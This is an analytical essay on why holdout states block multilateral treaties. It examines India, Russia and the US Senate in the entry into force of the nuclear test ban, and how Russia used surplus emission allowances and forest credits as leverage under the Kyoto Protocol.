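India had called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. But in January 1996 it demanded that the treaty enter into force only once all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban alone would freeze existing inequalities, since the five nuclear-weapon states had already tested as much as they needed to and could go on refining their weapons in laboratories. The five were never going to accept a ten-year deadline, and India's non-aligned allies came to doubt that it was serious about the demand.

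India objected to the clause itself on grounds of sovereignty. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept no language affecting its right to decide whether to join. Six days later India withdrew its stations from the monitoring system. The clause was based on cooperation with that system, yet it had led one of the states it was meant to cover to leave. Ramaker stated for the record that Article XIV left every state free to decide and did not authorise sanctions. He was right legally, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented, but India was objecting to the political pressure on a state that everyone could blame for holding up the treaty.

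On 8 August India proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough, apparently without its earlier condition about disarmament. It warned that it would otherwise block the text, and it did. The conference could not even agree to send its committee's report, without the treaty attached, to the UN General Assembly. The Belgian ambassador then used what was supposed to be a speech of thanks to have the text issued as an official conference document. Australia took it to New York, where the General Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. Ghose said that India would never sign the treaty, and that it would never enter into force as long as it contained Article XIV.

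The clause alone probably did not keep India out. In May 1996 a government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee had reportedly authorised nuclear tests before losing a confidence vote after 12 days, and India did test in 1998. But the clause allowed India's refusal to stop the treaty from entering into force for everyone else. India's offer of a 65-ratification threshold suggests that it might have let the others go ahead without it. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, judged India's likely reaction better than Weston did. He had warned in early June that making India's ratification decisive would turn the treaty into a "hot-button political issue" there.

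Being pivotal gives a state a reason to join only if it prefers the full agreement to none. A government that wants to keep the option of testing benefits from being pivotal, because its refusal keeps the treaty from entering into force, so it is not alone in being free of a legal ban.

### What Russia wanted from the list

Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's chief negotiator, later said that Russia had insisted on a fixed list of 44 states instead of a number. Russia wanted to avoid by every possible means, he said, a situation in which the treaty restrained Russia while the United States and its closest allies somehow escaped. He was speaking at a discussion of the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, on the thirtieth anniversary of the General Assembly vote, and Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026) reported his remarks.

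The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the following year, but the treaty did not become binding on it because the entry-into-force threshold had not been met. Russia had used the threshold for its ordinary purpose, as insurance against restraining itself alone.

But this explains a list of five better than a list of 44. A clause naming only the five nuclear powers would have protected Russia from American, British or French defection, and Sweden and the United States had both proposed versions of such a clause. Johnson relays a former US official's recollection that Moscow suggested something similar in a memo to Washington, under which the five would conclude the treaty among themselves and open it to others if the conference failed to finish by September 1996. This account of the memo is second-hand, but it fits what Berdennikov now says about Russia's main worry.

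The demand to include India, Israel and Pakistan must have had some other purpose. Johnson suggests that Russia wanted to be sure of China and thought China might not join without India. Berdennikov was in a position to know, but he spoke after Russia had revoked its ratification, when it suited Moscow to describe the clause as a wise precaution against the United States.

### Russia's revocation and the threats of 2025

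Vladimir Putin signed the law revoking Russia's ratification on 2 November 2023. The stated reason was to put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia kept its signature and said it would not test unless the United States did. The change was foreseeable. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, cited a Russian scholar's warning that Russia might not tolerate for long having ratified when the United States and China had not. (Lenta.ru still lists only eight missing states, leaving out Russia, and gives 178 ratifications.)

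The revocation qualifies the earlier point that a state loses its leverage when it deposits its instrument of ratification. The loss is permanent only if the treaty then enters into force. Until then, a change of policy can lead a state to revoke its ratification, and the treaty will again need that state to ratify. A treaty that takes decades to enter into force can therefore lose ratifications as well as gain them.

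On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also claimed that Russia and China were testing in secret. On 5 November Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing for possible tests.

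### Who is waiting for whom

Few governments openly oppose a test ban, and most of the holdout states say that another state should move first. Johnson's 2013 account of their reasons is the fullest. It draws partly on private conversations with officials and may be out of date.

China sent the treaty to its legislature around 2000 and has publicly supported it ever since. Officials in Beijing told Johnson in 2012 that China would be ready to ratify once it was clear that the United States would. They had considered ratifying first, to help the treaty's supporters in Washington, but decided that the Americans would accept the gesture and give nothing in return. They believed Russia had lost its leverage this way by ratifying in 2000.

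India officially says it "would not stand in the way" of entry into force, which is hard to interpret, since the treaty cannot enter into force without India. In private, Indian officials indicated that they might reconsider once the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan says it supports the treaty but will not join before India. Some of the Indians Johnson spoke to doubted that Pakistan would join even after India did.

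Israel, Egypt and Iran appear to be waiting for one another. Israel accepts the test ban itself but worries about intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as its Dimona nuclear facility. Some Israeli policymakers wanted Egypt and Iran to ratify in return. Egypt has tied joining the chemical weapons treaty to Israel's joining the NPT, and Johnson expected it to make a similar link for the test ban. Egypt and Iran have both declared support for the test ban. In 2016, according to an interview that Koplow cites, the head of the organisation preparing the treaty called Israel's ratification a matter of "when", not "if", but ten years later Israel still has not ratified.

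North Korea had conducted six nuclear tests by 2017 as part of an effort to prove that its weapons work, and Johnson thought it would join only after its whole nuclear policy changed. It is not known to be waiting for another state to join first. In the United States, the obstacle is the two-thirds Senate vote needed for ratification, and the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear review that it would not seek that vote.

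China, Russia, India and Pakistan are therefore all waiting for the United States, directly or through one another. American ratification might lead several of them to ratify, but it would not settle the stand-off in the Middle East or change North Korea's policy. The Middle Eastern states could in principle ratify on the same day, as Britain and France did in 1998, so that none had to go first, but this would not help if one of them did not want to join.

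This waiting is odd, because the entry-into-force clause already guarantees what the waiting states say they need. If Pakistan ratified tomorrow, the treaty would not bind it until India had ratified too. Some British officials hoped in 1996 that Pakistan would reason this way. A state that still refuses must have another motive. It may want to keep something to bargain with, as the Chinese officials said, or to avoid the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It may also prefer to keep the option of testing and use a rival's absence as an excuse.

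### Whether any of the nine has a price

Accounts of the treaty contain many guesses about what holdouts might ask for, but hardly any actual demands. Johnson, for example, speculated that Pakistan might seek the same access to nuclear trade that the United States granted India in 2008, and that Israel might trade its ratification for a tougher international line on Iran.

India came closest to stating terms for joining when it demanded a timetable for disarmament in 1996. Its conduct suggests that the demand was mainly a way to justify refusing. When 13 non-aligned states tried to strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament, India would not work with them. The Western nuclear powers said they would discuss further changes to the preamble only if India committed to signing, which it never did.

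The 2008 agreement on nuclear trade was a better opportunity to find out whether India would join the test ban. India badly wanted the agreement, which broke with a long-standing policy of refusing such trade to states outside the NPT. The Bush administration, which opposed the test ban itself, did not ask India to join in return, so nobody knows whether India would have agreed. Carlson suggests that countries that export nuclear technology could make ratification a condition of supply, but he admits this would be difficult while the United States and China, both exporters, have not ratified.

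The Obama administration tried something like a payment within the United States when it sought Senate approval for New START, a 2010 arms treaty with Russia. It reportedly promised 85 billion dollars for the nuclear laboratories and related programmes, but according to Johnson, this did not win over the most vocal opponents. She thought a similar offer was unlikely to work for the test ban, partly because the laboratories already had their money.

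The test proposed earlier for telling a bargaining holdout from a committed opponent has never been run, because no state has visibly accepted or rejected a serious offer in exchange for ratifying. North Korea looks like a committed opponent, at least under its present policy. The other cases remain uncertain.

One reason for the lack of offers is that each ratification is worth little on its own. If other states paid Egypt to ratify, eight required states would still be missing. If they promised to pay only once the treaty entered into force, Egypt's payment would depend on North Korea and the US Senate. A single state committed to refusing therefore makes it hard to strike a deal with any other holdout.

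The ratifying states also have much less to gain from entry into force than one would expect, because they already have a large part of what the treaty promised.

### What works without entry into force

The treaty's monitoring network is largely running, although the treaty is not in force. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna in November 1996 because the treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect the vibrations and low-frequency sound of an explosion, on land and under water, and sample the air for radioactive traces. Carlson reports that 297 of the 337 facilities had been certified by March 2019. The signatories, including those that have not ratified, funded the commission's annual budget of about 132 million dollars.

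The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. After the first test, in 2006, more than 20 stations contributed data and member states had a preliminary analysis within two hours. The network's main gaps are political. Koplow notes that China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan have been slow to build stations or unwilling to share data from them before the treaty takes effect.

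Most nuclear powers have also stopped testing. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states made their last tests by 1996, and India and Pakistan declared moratoria after testing in 1998. Johnson believes the treaty restrained India and Pakistan, because weapons scientists in several countries told her they would otherwise have expected to carry out more tests. Governments also had other reasons to stop, including cost and diplomatic isolation, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. In 2016 the five stated jointly that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which implies that signatories may not test. Carlson doubts that later American administrations feel bound by this. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they have no duty to respect the treaty's object and purpose.

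The most important thing missing is on-site inspection, which nobody can demand until the treaty is in force. A member could then request a visit to a suspicious location, and the inspection would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved. The procedures for compulsory consultation and for settling disputes are also suspended. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which the sensors may miss or fail to distinguish from other events. When Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing in 2025, neither side could use an inspection to settle the question.

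### Ways round the clause

Lawyers have proposed several ways to bring the treaty's provisions into effect without all 44 states. The most obvious is to amend Article XIV, but this is also the least feasible because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after entry into force, and even then a single party can veto a change.

The ratifying states could instead agree to waive the Annex 2 requirement. In Carlson's version, they would declare in a protocol or resolution that they no longer insist on the missing ratifications. He argues that if they all then set up the treaty's institutions and behaved as though it were in force, it would come into force legally as well. The Article XIV conferences might adopt such a measure, although the negotiators deliberately left a waiver power out of the text in 1996. Carlson thinks every ratifying state would have to agree, because the others could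 not force the treaty on a state that had ratified on the understanding that all 44 would be bound. He considers it unrealistic to expect unanimity.

Provisional application would require less of reluctant states. Johnson describes a special conference at which ratifying states would agree to apply the treaty among themselves until it enters into force. Ratifying states that objected could opt out, and states that had signed but not ratified could opt in by a government decision, which might avoid a vote in the legislature. Austria proposed a similar arrangement in 1995, but the United States objected that provisional application would lack the legal force to investigate a suspected violator that refused to cooperate. Carlson also considers a narrower form, in which willing states would provisionally accept only the ban itself. This would not require changes to any common institutions.

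Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposes a second treaty. This "implementing agreement" would adopt most of the test ban's text and let each state waive the Annex 2 requirement for itself. There is a precedent in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Governments rewrote its seabed mining rules through a separate agreement in 1994, before the convention had entered into force. The individual waiver comes from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. That treaty also nominally required every eligible state to ratify before it took effect, but a ratifier could choose to be bound at once. Within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. It took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile in 1994 and for Cuba, the last eligible state, in 2002.

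Koplow's scheme has the advantage that no outside state can veto it. Carlson worries that it would split the test ban into two regimes and that some states might need to ratify again. It is also uncertain whether starting without the holdouts would increase or reduce the pressure on them to join.

A more basic difficulty is that a treaty among only the willing states would leave out most of those with nuclear weapons. Of the nine states that now have them, only Britain and France have ratified the test ban and kept their ratifications. Nearly all the other ratifiers have already agreed under the NPT not to have nuclear weapons. The treaty would therefore mostly forbid testing by states that have no weapons to test, and its inspectors could not demand entry to sites in Russia, China or the United States. Koplow observes that most arms control treaties have grown gradually, and that the NPT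 gained China and France only in 1992, but the NPT had the United States and the Soviet Union from the start.

These proposals would be far more valuable if only one or two states were missing. If North Korea were the only one of the 44 that had not ratified, a waiver would bring the other eight nuclear-armed states under a binding ban with inspections. Carlson reports general agreement that something should be done in that situation, but not on what. If the ratifying states settled the procedure in advance, the last holdout would have much less leverage, because it would know that they could proceed without it.

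## Legislatures as holdouts: the Byrd–Hagel resolution and the Senate's test-ban vote

President Clinton's government signed both the Kyoto Protocol and the CTBT, but under the US Constitution a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate voted down the CTBT and never received the Kyoto Protocol. In such cases the holdout is a legislature, or a minority of its members large enough to block consent. Foreign governments have to judge what the holdout wants, and they often rely on the account of a president who may gain by exaggerating its objections.

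### Win-sets and the advantage of a difficult legislature

Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game in which each government bargains with other governments at one table and with its own legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. A country's win-set is all the international deals that would win the necessary majority at home. Legislators can only vote yes or no, because any change they made would reopen the talks abroad. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

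A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also lets other governments push harder. According to the Schelling conjecture, a small win-set can strengthen a negotiator's position, because he can say that he would gladly accept the other side's proposal but could never get it through at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for instance, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

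Suppose two governments are dividing a gain of 100. The foreign legislature insists on at least 20 and the home legislature on at least 30, so the home country can get anything from 30 to 80. If the negotiators settle in the middle, it gets 55. If the home legislature insists on 60 instead, the middle of the remaining range is 70, so the home country gets 15 more. But if it insists on 85, at most 15 is left for the foreign country, which is less than the foreign legislature will accept, and there is no deal.

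Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it wants to, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get the deal ratified. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a government that has changed its mind may prefer to blame its legislature. Win-sets are smaller where legislators lose little without an agreement, which Putnam expects to be more common in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States.

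Earlier models treated the legislature as a fixed constraint that mattered only if it preferred no deal to the one the negotiators would otherwise have reached. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys modelled a legislature that can also reject an acceptable deal because it expects a better one in the next round. Two negotiators take turns making offers, each deal needs the legislature's approval, and failure is the worst outcome for all three. Under these assumptions, the conjecture holds very broadly. The legislature helps the negotiator whose offers it prefers, and it has more influence when it is more patient.

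A patient legislature can greatly increase its negotiator's share of the gain. Suppose a deal is worth 90 per cent as much to both negotiators if it comes one round later. Without a legislature, the negotiator who receives the first offer gets about 47 per cent of the gain. If that negotiator has a legislature that receives a tiny fraction of the negotiator's share, and to which the deal loses only 2 per cent of its value with a round's delay, the negotiator's share rises to 83 per cent by Humphreys' formula, because the other side is in effect bargaining with the legislature.

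There are exceptions. A legislature that gains nothing from either side's offer has no influence. If the negotiators are very impatient and already want similar things, a legislature can leave both worse off, because one may win the legislature's approval by changing something that matters a lot to the other. Humphreys also finds that a legislature helps its own negotiator most by taking a hard line on points the two sides dispute. If it objects to something they agree on, the other side may be able to satisfy it with a concession that does nothing for the home negotiator.

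*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups bargaining over a fixed surplus and finds that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires for ratification, whatever the group's size. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why using an imagined treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of senators were enough, Canada could propose a deal that was good for only 26 states, but under the two-thirds rule it has to satisfy 34.

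Delegating the negotiation to a committee has the opposite effect, because members outside the committee expect little and so will accept less. Sethi and Yoo's example is a 1944 water treaty that gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mostly Californian farmers used, in exchange for Rio Grande water that only Texas could use. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which handled important parts of the negotiation, had a Texan chairman. The need for 64 of 96 votes limited how far Mexico could play the states off against each other.

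Both models assume there is a gain to share, and Humphreys also assumes that failure hurts the legislature. They are therefore of little use in explaining a senator who would rather have no treaty. McLean and Stone found in their regressions that states where ratification was harder did not generally receive better quotas under Kyoto.

### What 95 senators voted for

In 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate new emission limits for industrialised countries only. The Clinton administration accepted this against the advice of several members of Congress, and many senators felt ignored. On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska.

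The Byrd–Hagel resolution declared that the United States should not sign a climate protocol that set new limits for Annex I parties unless it also set new, specific and scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same compliance period. It also opposed signing any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution was not legally binding. But Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, point out that the administration would have had to change the minds of at least 67 senators to ratify a treaty that ignored it. (The minimum was really 62, because five senators had not voted, but that was hardly easier.)

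The Congressional Record transcript *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows how differently senators understood the text they supported.

| Senator | View of a climate treaty | What he took the resolution to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hagel, Nebraska | Doubted that one was needed | A rejection of the administration's negotiating position |
| Byrd, West Virginia | Wanted one that also bound developing countries | Support for US negotiators; poorer countries could start with modest limits |
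| Ford, Kentucky | Feared job losses, especially in coal mining | Limits on what negotiators could accept, with no exemption for China and India |
| Kerry, Massachusetts | Wanted one | A change of negotiating tactics; poorer countries could take some years longer |
| Roberts, Kansas | Feared the cost to farmers | Opposition to any legally binding UN treaty on greenhouse gases |

Kerry said openly that some of the resolution's sponsors did not want any treaty. He and Hagel also disagreed about emissions trading, which lets a country pay for reductions elsewhere instead of making them all itself. Kerry considered it vital and understood that Byrd would allow it, while Hagel opposed it in any form. A treaty with emissions trading might therefore have gained some votes and lost others. The vote showed that 95 senators accepted the two conditions as a minimum, but not how many would have supported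 a treaty that met them.

### How the resolution worked at Kyoto

Byrd later described the resolution as a way to strengthen the administration's hand, since American negotiators could point out that Congress was watching them. His description closely matches the Schelling conjecture. Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about what followed. One German recalled that the US delegation used the resolution to demand flexibility in how countries could meet their targets. Another said that the Americans also used it to seek commitments from developing countries, which other delegations regarded as wishful thinking.

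The Americans got much of what they wanted on flexibility, including emissions trading. This made compliance cheaper, which partly addressed the Senate's second condition, though not in a form that Hagel would accept. They got nothing on the first condition. European governments could not satisfy it with a concession of their own, because the commitments had to come from countries such as China, which refused them. The administration had also agreed in Berlin to exempt developing countries, so the Senate was objecting to something the American and European negotiators had agreed on. In Humphreys' model, this kind of disagreement helps a negotiator least.

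The US delegation then weakened its own position. It had held out for returning emissions to 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. The United States then accepted a 7 per cent cut. According to one German interviewee, the Europeans concluded that they could get a deal on their own terms. Giving way after Gore's arrival made it hard to believe that the Senate had been holding the delegation back.

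The interviewees gave several reasons why Europeans took the resolution for a tactic. Europeans knew little about how the Senate worked, and many thought a determined president could get his way. Some noted that parliaments often pass resolutions that governments then ignore. Others considered ratification the Americans' own problem, or could not tell whether hints of trouble in the Senate were real or "part of a poker game". A threat to refuse ratification is most useful to a negotiator when it is true, so the best reply came from a Norwegian interviewee, who said the resolution could have been both sincere and a bargaining chip.

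Several interviewees thought the European delegations had not misread the Senate and knew that ratification was unlikely. At least one interview took place about a decade after Kyoto, and a European negotiator might find it easier to admit to a misjudgement than to knowingly agreeing to a treaty the Americans would not join. Hovi and colleagues also tested the idea that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weaker one with it, but found less support for this.

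Two interviewees linked the 55 per cent threshold to the risk of an American refusal, saying it was low enough for the Protocol to enter into force without the United States. Another said the Europeans had not wanted to give the United States a veto. Others recalled that hardly anyone at Kyoto had considered a treaty without the Americans. Whatever the negotiators intended, the threshold meant that the Senate could keep the United States out but could not by itself stop the treaty from entering into force.

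### Clinton's signature and Bush's rejection

The United States signed the Protocol in November 1998, within 24 hours of Argentina's announcement that it would accept a voluntary emissions target. The administration had been seeking such commitments to change the Senate's mind. One American interviewee said the administration was never going to submit the Protocol without commitments from the most important developing countries, because the Senate would have torn it apart. The administration did not get those commitments, so it did not ask for a vote.

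Many interviewees were less charitable. The explanation that received the most support, and the harshest criticism, was that Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate before Kyoto and mainly wanted to look climate-friendly. In this account, an ambitious target would impress foreign governments and environmentalists, and Congress would take the blame if the United States stayed out. Supporters pointed out that the White House had no strategy for winning over senators. Both accounts could be partly true, since an administration with no hope of early ratification might still have believed that a signed treaty would help later.

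In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected the Protocol. He said it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would damage the American economy. He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote, though the Senate never voted on the Protocol itself. Bush had already opposed the Protocol during his election campaign, so this was a voluntary defection, even if he could present it as respect for the Senate. His decision greatly increased Russia's leverage over the countries that remained.

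### The test-ban vote of 1999

The Senate did vote on the CTBT, on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". Because all 100 senators were present, the treaty needed 67 votes. It fell 19 short, and 34 opponents would have been enough to defeat it. It is one of only 22 treaties that the Senate has rejected in a floor vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

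The opponents, most of them Republicans, argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise American nuclear weapons and that other countries would cheat without being caught. The argument about cheating had some substance, but rejecting the treaty also blocked the on-site inspections that would help to expose it. The argument about modernisation was an objection to the ban itself, so no foreign government could have answered it with any concession short of allowing the United States to test.

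The Senate's opposition kept the United States, the largest emitter, out of the Kyoto Protocol, but the other states could still bring it into force. The CTBT requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, so even if the other 43 had ratified, 34 American senators could still have kept the treaty from binding any of them. Every other state on the list can block the treaty in the same way, whatever its domestic procedure, so the treaty has to get through even the most difficult of the 44 ratification processes.

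It also meant that the Senate had little to lose by rejecting the treaty. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban could not enter into force without the United States, so the country did not risk being left out of a treaty that bound others. The other nuclear powers were also mostly not testing. Because having no agreement would do little harm, there was little room for a deal that could pass, as Putnam's theory predicts.

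Later presidents have avoided another vote. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he lacked the votes, and Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010. Joe Biden supported the treaty without pressing the Senate to reconsider it. A president has good reason to avoid a second defeat, but without a vote, foreign governments learn little about whether the Senate's position has changed.

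### When a concession is worth making

The test-ban vote was much closer to a refusal than to a demand for better terms. Byrd–Hagel had elements of both. Byrd seems to have been bargaining, because he named conditions that other countries could in principle have met and said that developing countries might begin modestly. Other senators probably liked the conditions because they expected nobody to meet them. Since China would not accept binding limits, nobody found out which motive was more common.

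A foreign government needs to know whether a concession would win the 67th vote. Suppose 55 of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution would have supported a treaty that met the resolution's two conditions, while the other 40 wanted no treaty. The resolution would still have passed unanimously, but the treaty would have failed even with the votes of the five absent senators. Concessions that satisfy a legislature's leading moderates can therefore achieve nothing if more than a third of its members would reject any treaty.

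A government that suspects a bluff should also consider how sure it needs to be before making a lower offer. Suppose, in the earlier example, that it does not know whether the other country's legislature will settle for 30 or needs 60. An offer of 60 will pass either way and leaves the government 40. An offer of 45 leaves it 55 if the legislature is bluffing and nothing if it is not. The lower offer is better only if the government is more than about 73 per cent sure of a bluff. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but a unanimous vote four months before a conference is a poor reason for such confidence.

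The higher offer is less attractive if the legislature might reject that too, particularly in a treaty with many parties. The flexible rules that helped bring the United States to a deal at Kyoto stayed in the text after it left. Other governments would risk less by offering such terms only to states that have deposited their instruments of ratification. Putnam notes that they can also ask a negotiator to secure room for compromise at home before the talks begin. The Senate had already made public, before Kyoto, how little room the American negotiators had.

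## Emission allowances as payment: surplus permits and forest credits under Kyoto

The emissions trading that American negotiators won at Kyoto also gave governments a new way to pay a reluctant state. They could set its emission limit above its likely emissions and let it sell the difference, so no other government had to budget for the payment at the time. Russia, Ukraine and several other post-communist countries received such limits.

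### How Russia came to have allowances to spare

Each country with a Kyoto limit received emission allowances, called assigned amount units, for 2008 to 2012. One allowance covered a tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing by the carbon market analysis firm Point Carbon, gives the formula as emissions in a base year (usually 1990), times the country's target as a share of those emissions, times five, the number of years covered. A country that had emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 10 per cent therefore received 450,000 allowances. If it needed fewer, it could sell the rest to another country with a limit.

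Russia's target was 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions. *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords*, by the Dutch government researchers den Elzen and de Moor (2001), puts those emissions at 829 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 3,040 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Russia could therefore expect some 15.2 billion allowances. But its economy had collapsed after 1990. According to the Russian inventory that Douma and Ratsiborinskaya cite, emissions in 1999 were 38 per cent below the 1990 level, or about 1,885 million tonnes.

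The table shows Russia's surplus under different assumptions about its emissions from 2008 to 2012. The prices come from 2001 and 2002 economic models, the higher one with the United States in the market and the lower one without it.

| Russia's emissions in 2008–12 | Surplus per year (million tonnes) | Surplus over five years | Yearly value at $11.10 a tonne | Yearly value at $2.30 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
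| Unchanged from 1999 | 1,155 | 5,776 | $12.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 25% below 1990 | 760 | 3,800 | $8.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Point Carbon's estimate of 2012 | 1,175 | 5,873 | $13.0 billion | $2.7 billion |

The second row is based on a 2007 Russian forecast for carbon dioxide at the end of 2012, applied here to all gases and all five years. The actual surplus was larger. With the 1990 figure used here, Point Carbon's estimate implies average emissions of about 1.9 billion tonnes a year. The true average was probably higher, because Russia's carbon dioxide emissions had already grown by 11 per cent between 1999 and 2004, and countries sometimes revise their 1990 figures.

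Kyoto's rules required every seller to keep a reserve equal to the lower of 90 per cent of its allowances and five times its latest annual emissions. For Russia the emissions figure was lower, so it could have sold its whole surplus.

### The loss of the largest buyer

The US rejection of the Protocol made Russia's ratification indispensable, but it also removed most of the expected value of Russia's allowances, because the United States would have been their largest buyer.

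Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation*, modelled trading among industrialised and post-communist countries in 2010. If the United States had taken part, it would have bought 63 per cent of all the allowances traded. Without it, the former Soviet and Eastern European states had 1,291 million surplus allowances a year and the remaining countries needed only 1,093 million, so the price would fall to zero if the sellers competed.

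The sellers could avoid this by holding back allowances, and Löschel and Zhang compared three ways of doing so. The table shows their figures converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Scenario for 2010 | Price per tonne | Allowances traded (millions) | Gain to former Soviet states | Real emission cuts (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States takes part | $11.10 | 1,768 | $14.4 billion | 1,686 |
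| No United States, sellers compete | 0 | 1,093 | 0 | 0 |
| Only former Soviet states hold back | $9.70 | 690 | $3.6 billion | 514 |
| Both groups of sellers hold back separately | $12.40 | 609 | $4.4 billion | 534 |
| Both groups act as a cartel | $18.00 | 461 | $4.8 billion | 632 |

Even a successful cartel would have earned the former Soviet states only a third of what they could have expected with the United States in the market. It would also have been hard to keep together, because each member could gain by selling a little more than its share.

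Other models gave different prices, but most also showed a fall. Den Elzen and de Moor, who also allowed for credits from projects in developing countries, got a price of about $2.30 a tonne if sellers sold their whole surplus. They thought $4 to $5.50 more likely, because former Soviet sellers would earn most by keeping 40 per cent of their surplus off the market. In *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading*, Böhringer and Löschel (2003) also found a huge fall in sellers' revenue. In *On the Consequences of the US Withdrawal from the Kyoto-Bonn Protocol*, Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo (2001) found a smaller fall in the price than most studies did when their model let technology respond to climate policy.

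Officials in Moscow had apparently also calculated that few buyers would remain, according to *Russia Holds Key to Kyoto Ratification* (2003), an article from the environmental group Bellona. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, claimed that economic growth and stricter limits later on would turn Russia into a buyer. He was badly wrong about the period to 2012, but the doubts about buyers were reasonable.

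The other governments therefore had to offer Russia more to ratify just as the allowances they had already given it were losing value.

### Forest credits at Bonn and Marrakesh

In July 2001, governments meeting in Bonn agreed that countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their forests and farmland toward their targets. The EU had resisted generous rules on this while the United States was still in the talks, and the dispute had helped wreck a conference in The Hague the previous November. The EU gave way once the Americans had left. Böhringer (2001), in *Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn*, argues that only this concession to Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia saved the Protocol.

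The Bonn deal capped each country's credits for managing existing forests. Russia's cap was 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year (about 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide). Almost every other government considered the deal closed, but at Marrakesh in November Russia demanded a new cap and got 33 million tonnes of carbon a year (121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide). Löschel and Zhang attribute this directly to the bargaining power Russia gained from the US withdrawal.

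Den Elzen and de Moor estimated the effect of all the forest and farmland credits on each country's target.

| | Credits per year (million tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Target before credits (% of 1990 emissions) | Target after credits (% of 1990 emissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 151 | 100.0 | 105.0 |
| Japan | 60 | 95.1 | 100.1 |
| Canada | 68 | 94.0 | 105.2 |
| New Zealand | 29 | 100.0 | 140.3 |
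| Western Europe | 74 | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| All Annex I parties except the United States | 440 | 98.0 | 101.7 |

McLean and Stone report that the average target rose from 96.6 to 101 per cent, apparently using a simple average of the national targets, which gives Liechtenstein the same weight as Russia. Weighting countries by their emissions makes little difference. The average then rises from 96.4 to 100 per cent with the United States and from 98 to 101.7 per cent without it. Either way, the credits removed the entire cut that countries had promised, unless the carbon absorbed by forests is counted as part of the effort.

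Japan and Russia gained about five percentage points each, but the credits were worth more to Japan. Japan expected to exceed its limit, so each credit spared it a tonne of cuts at home or purchases abroad. By Löschel and Zhang's figures, the credits lowered the carbon dioxide reduction Japan needed in 2010 by about a sixth. They were worth less to Russia because it already had more allowances than it could expect to sell.

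In den Elzen and de Moor's model, the extra credits from Marrakesh made the former Soviet states as a group worse off. They sold slightly more allowances, but the price fell by an eighth, and their yearly gain dropped from $2.55 billion to $2.33 billion. They could have avoided the loss by holding back the extra credits, but the credits would have earned nothing at the time. Forest credits also could not be carried over into a later period, although Russia could have used them first and saved its ordinary allowances. Russia may have wanted the credits mainly as insurance against faster growth, or as a diplomatic success that its government could show at home.

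### What countries sold, and what was left over

Trading in surplus allowances began in 2008. By September 2012, according to Point Carbon, governments had sold 314 million of them in 56 deals. Most contracts were confidential, so the volumes and prices are estimates.

| Date | Approximate price per allowance |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | €14 |
| 2009 | €10 |
| 2010 | €7–10 |
| Late 2011 | €4–6 |
| Early 2012 | €2–3 |
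| Mid-2012 | Under €2 |

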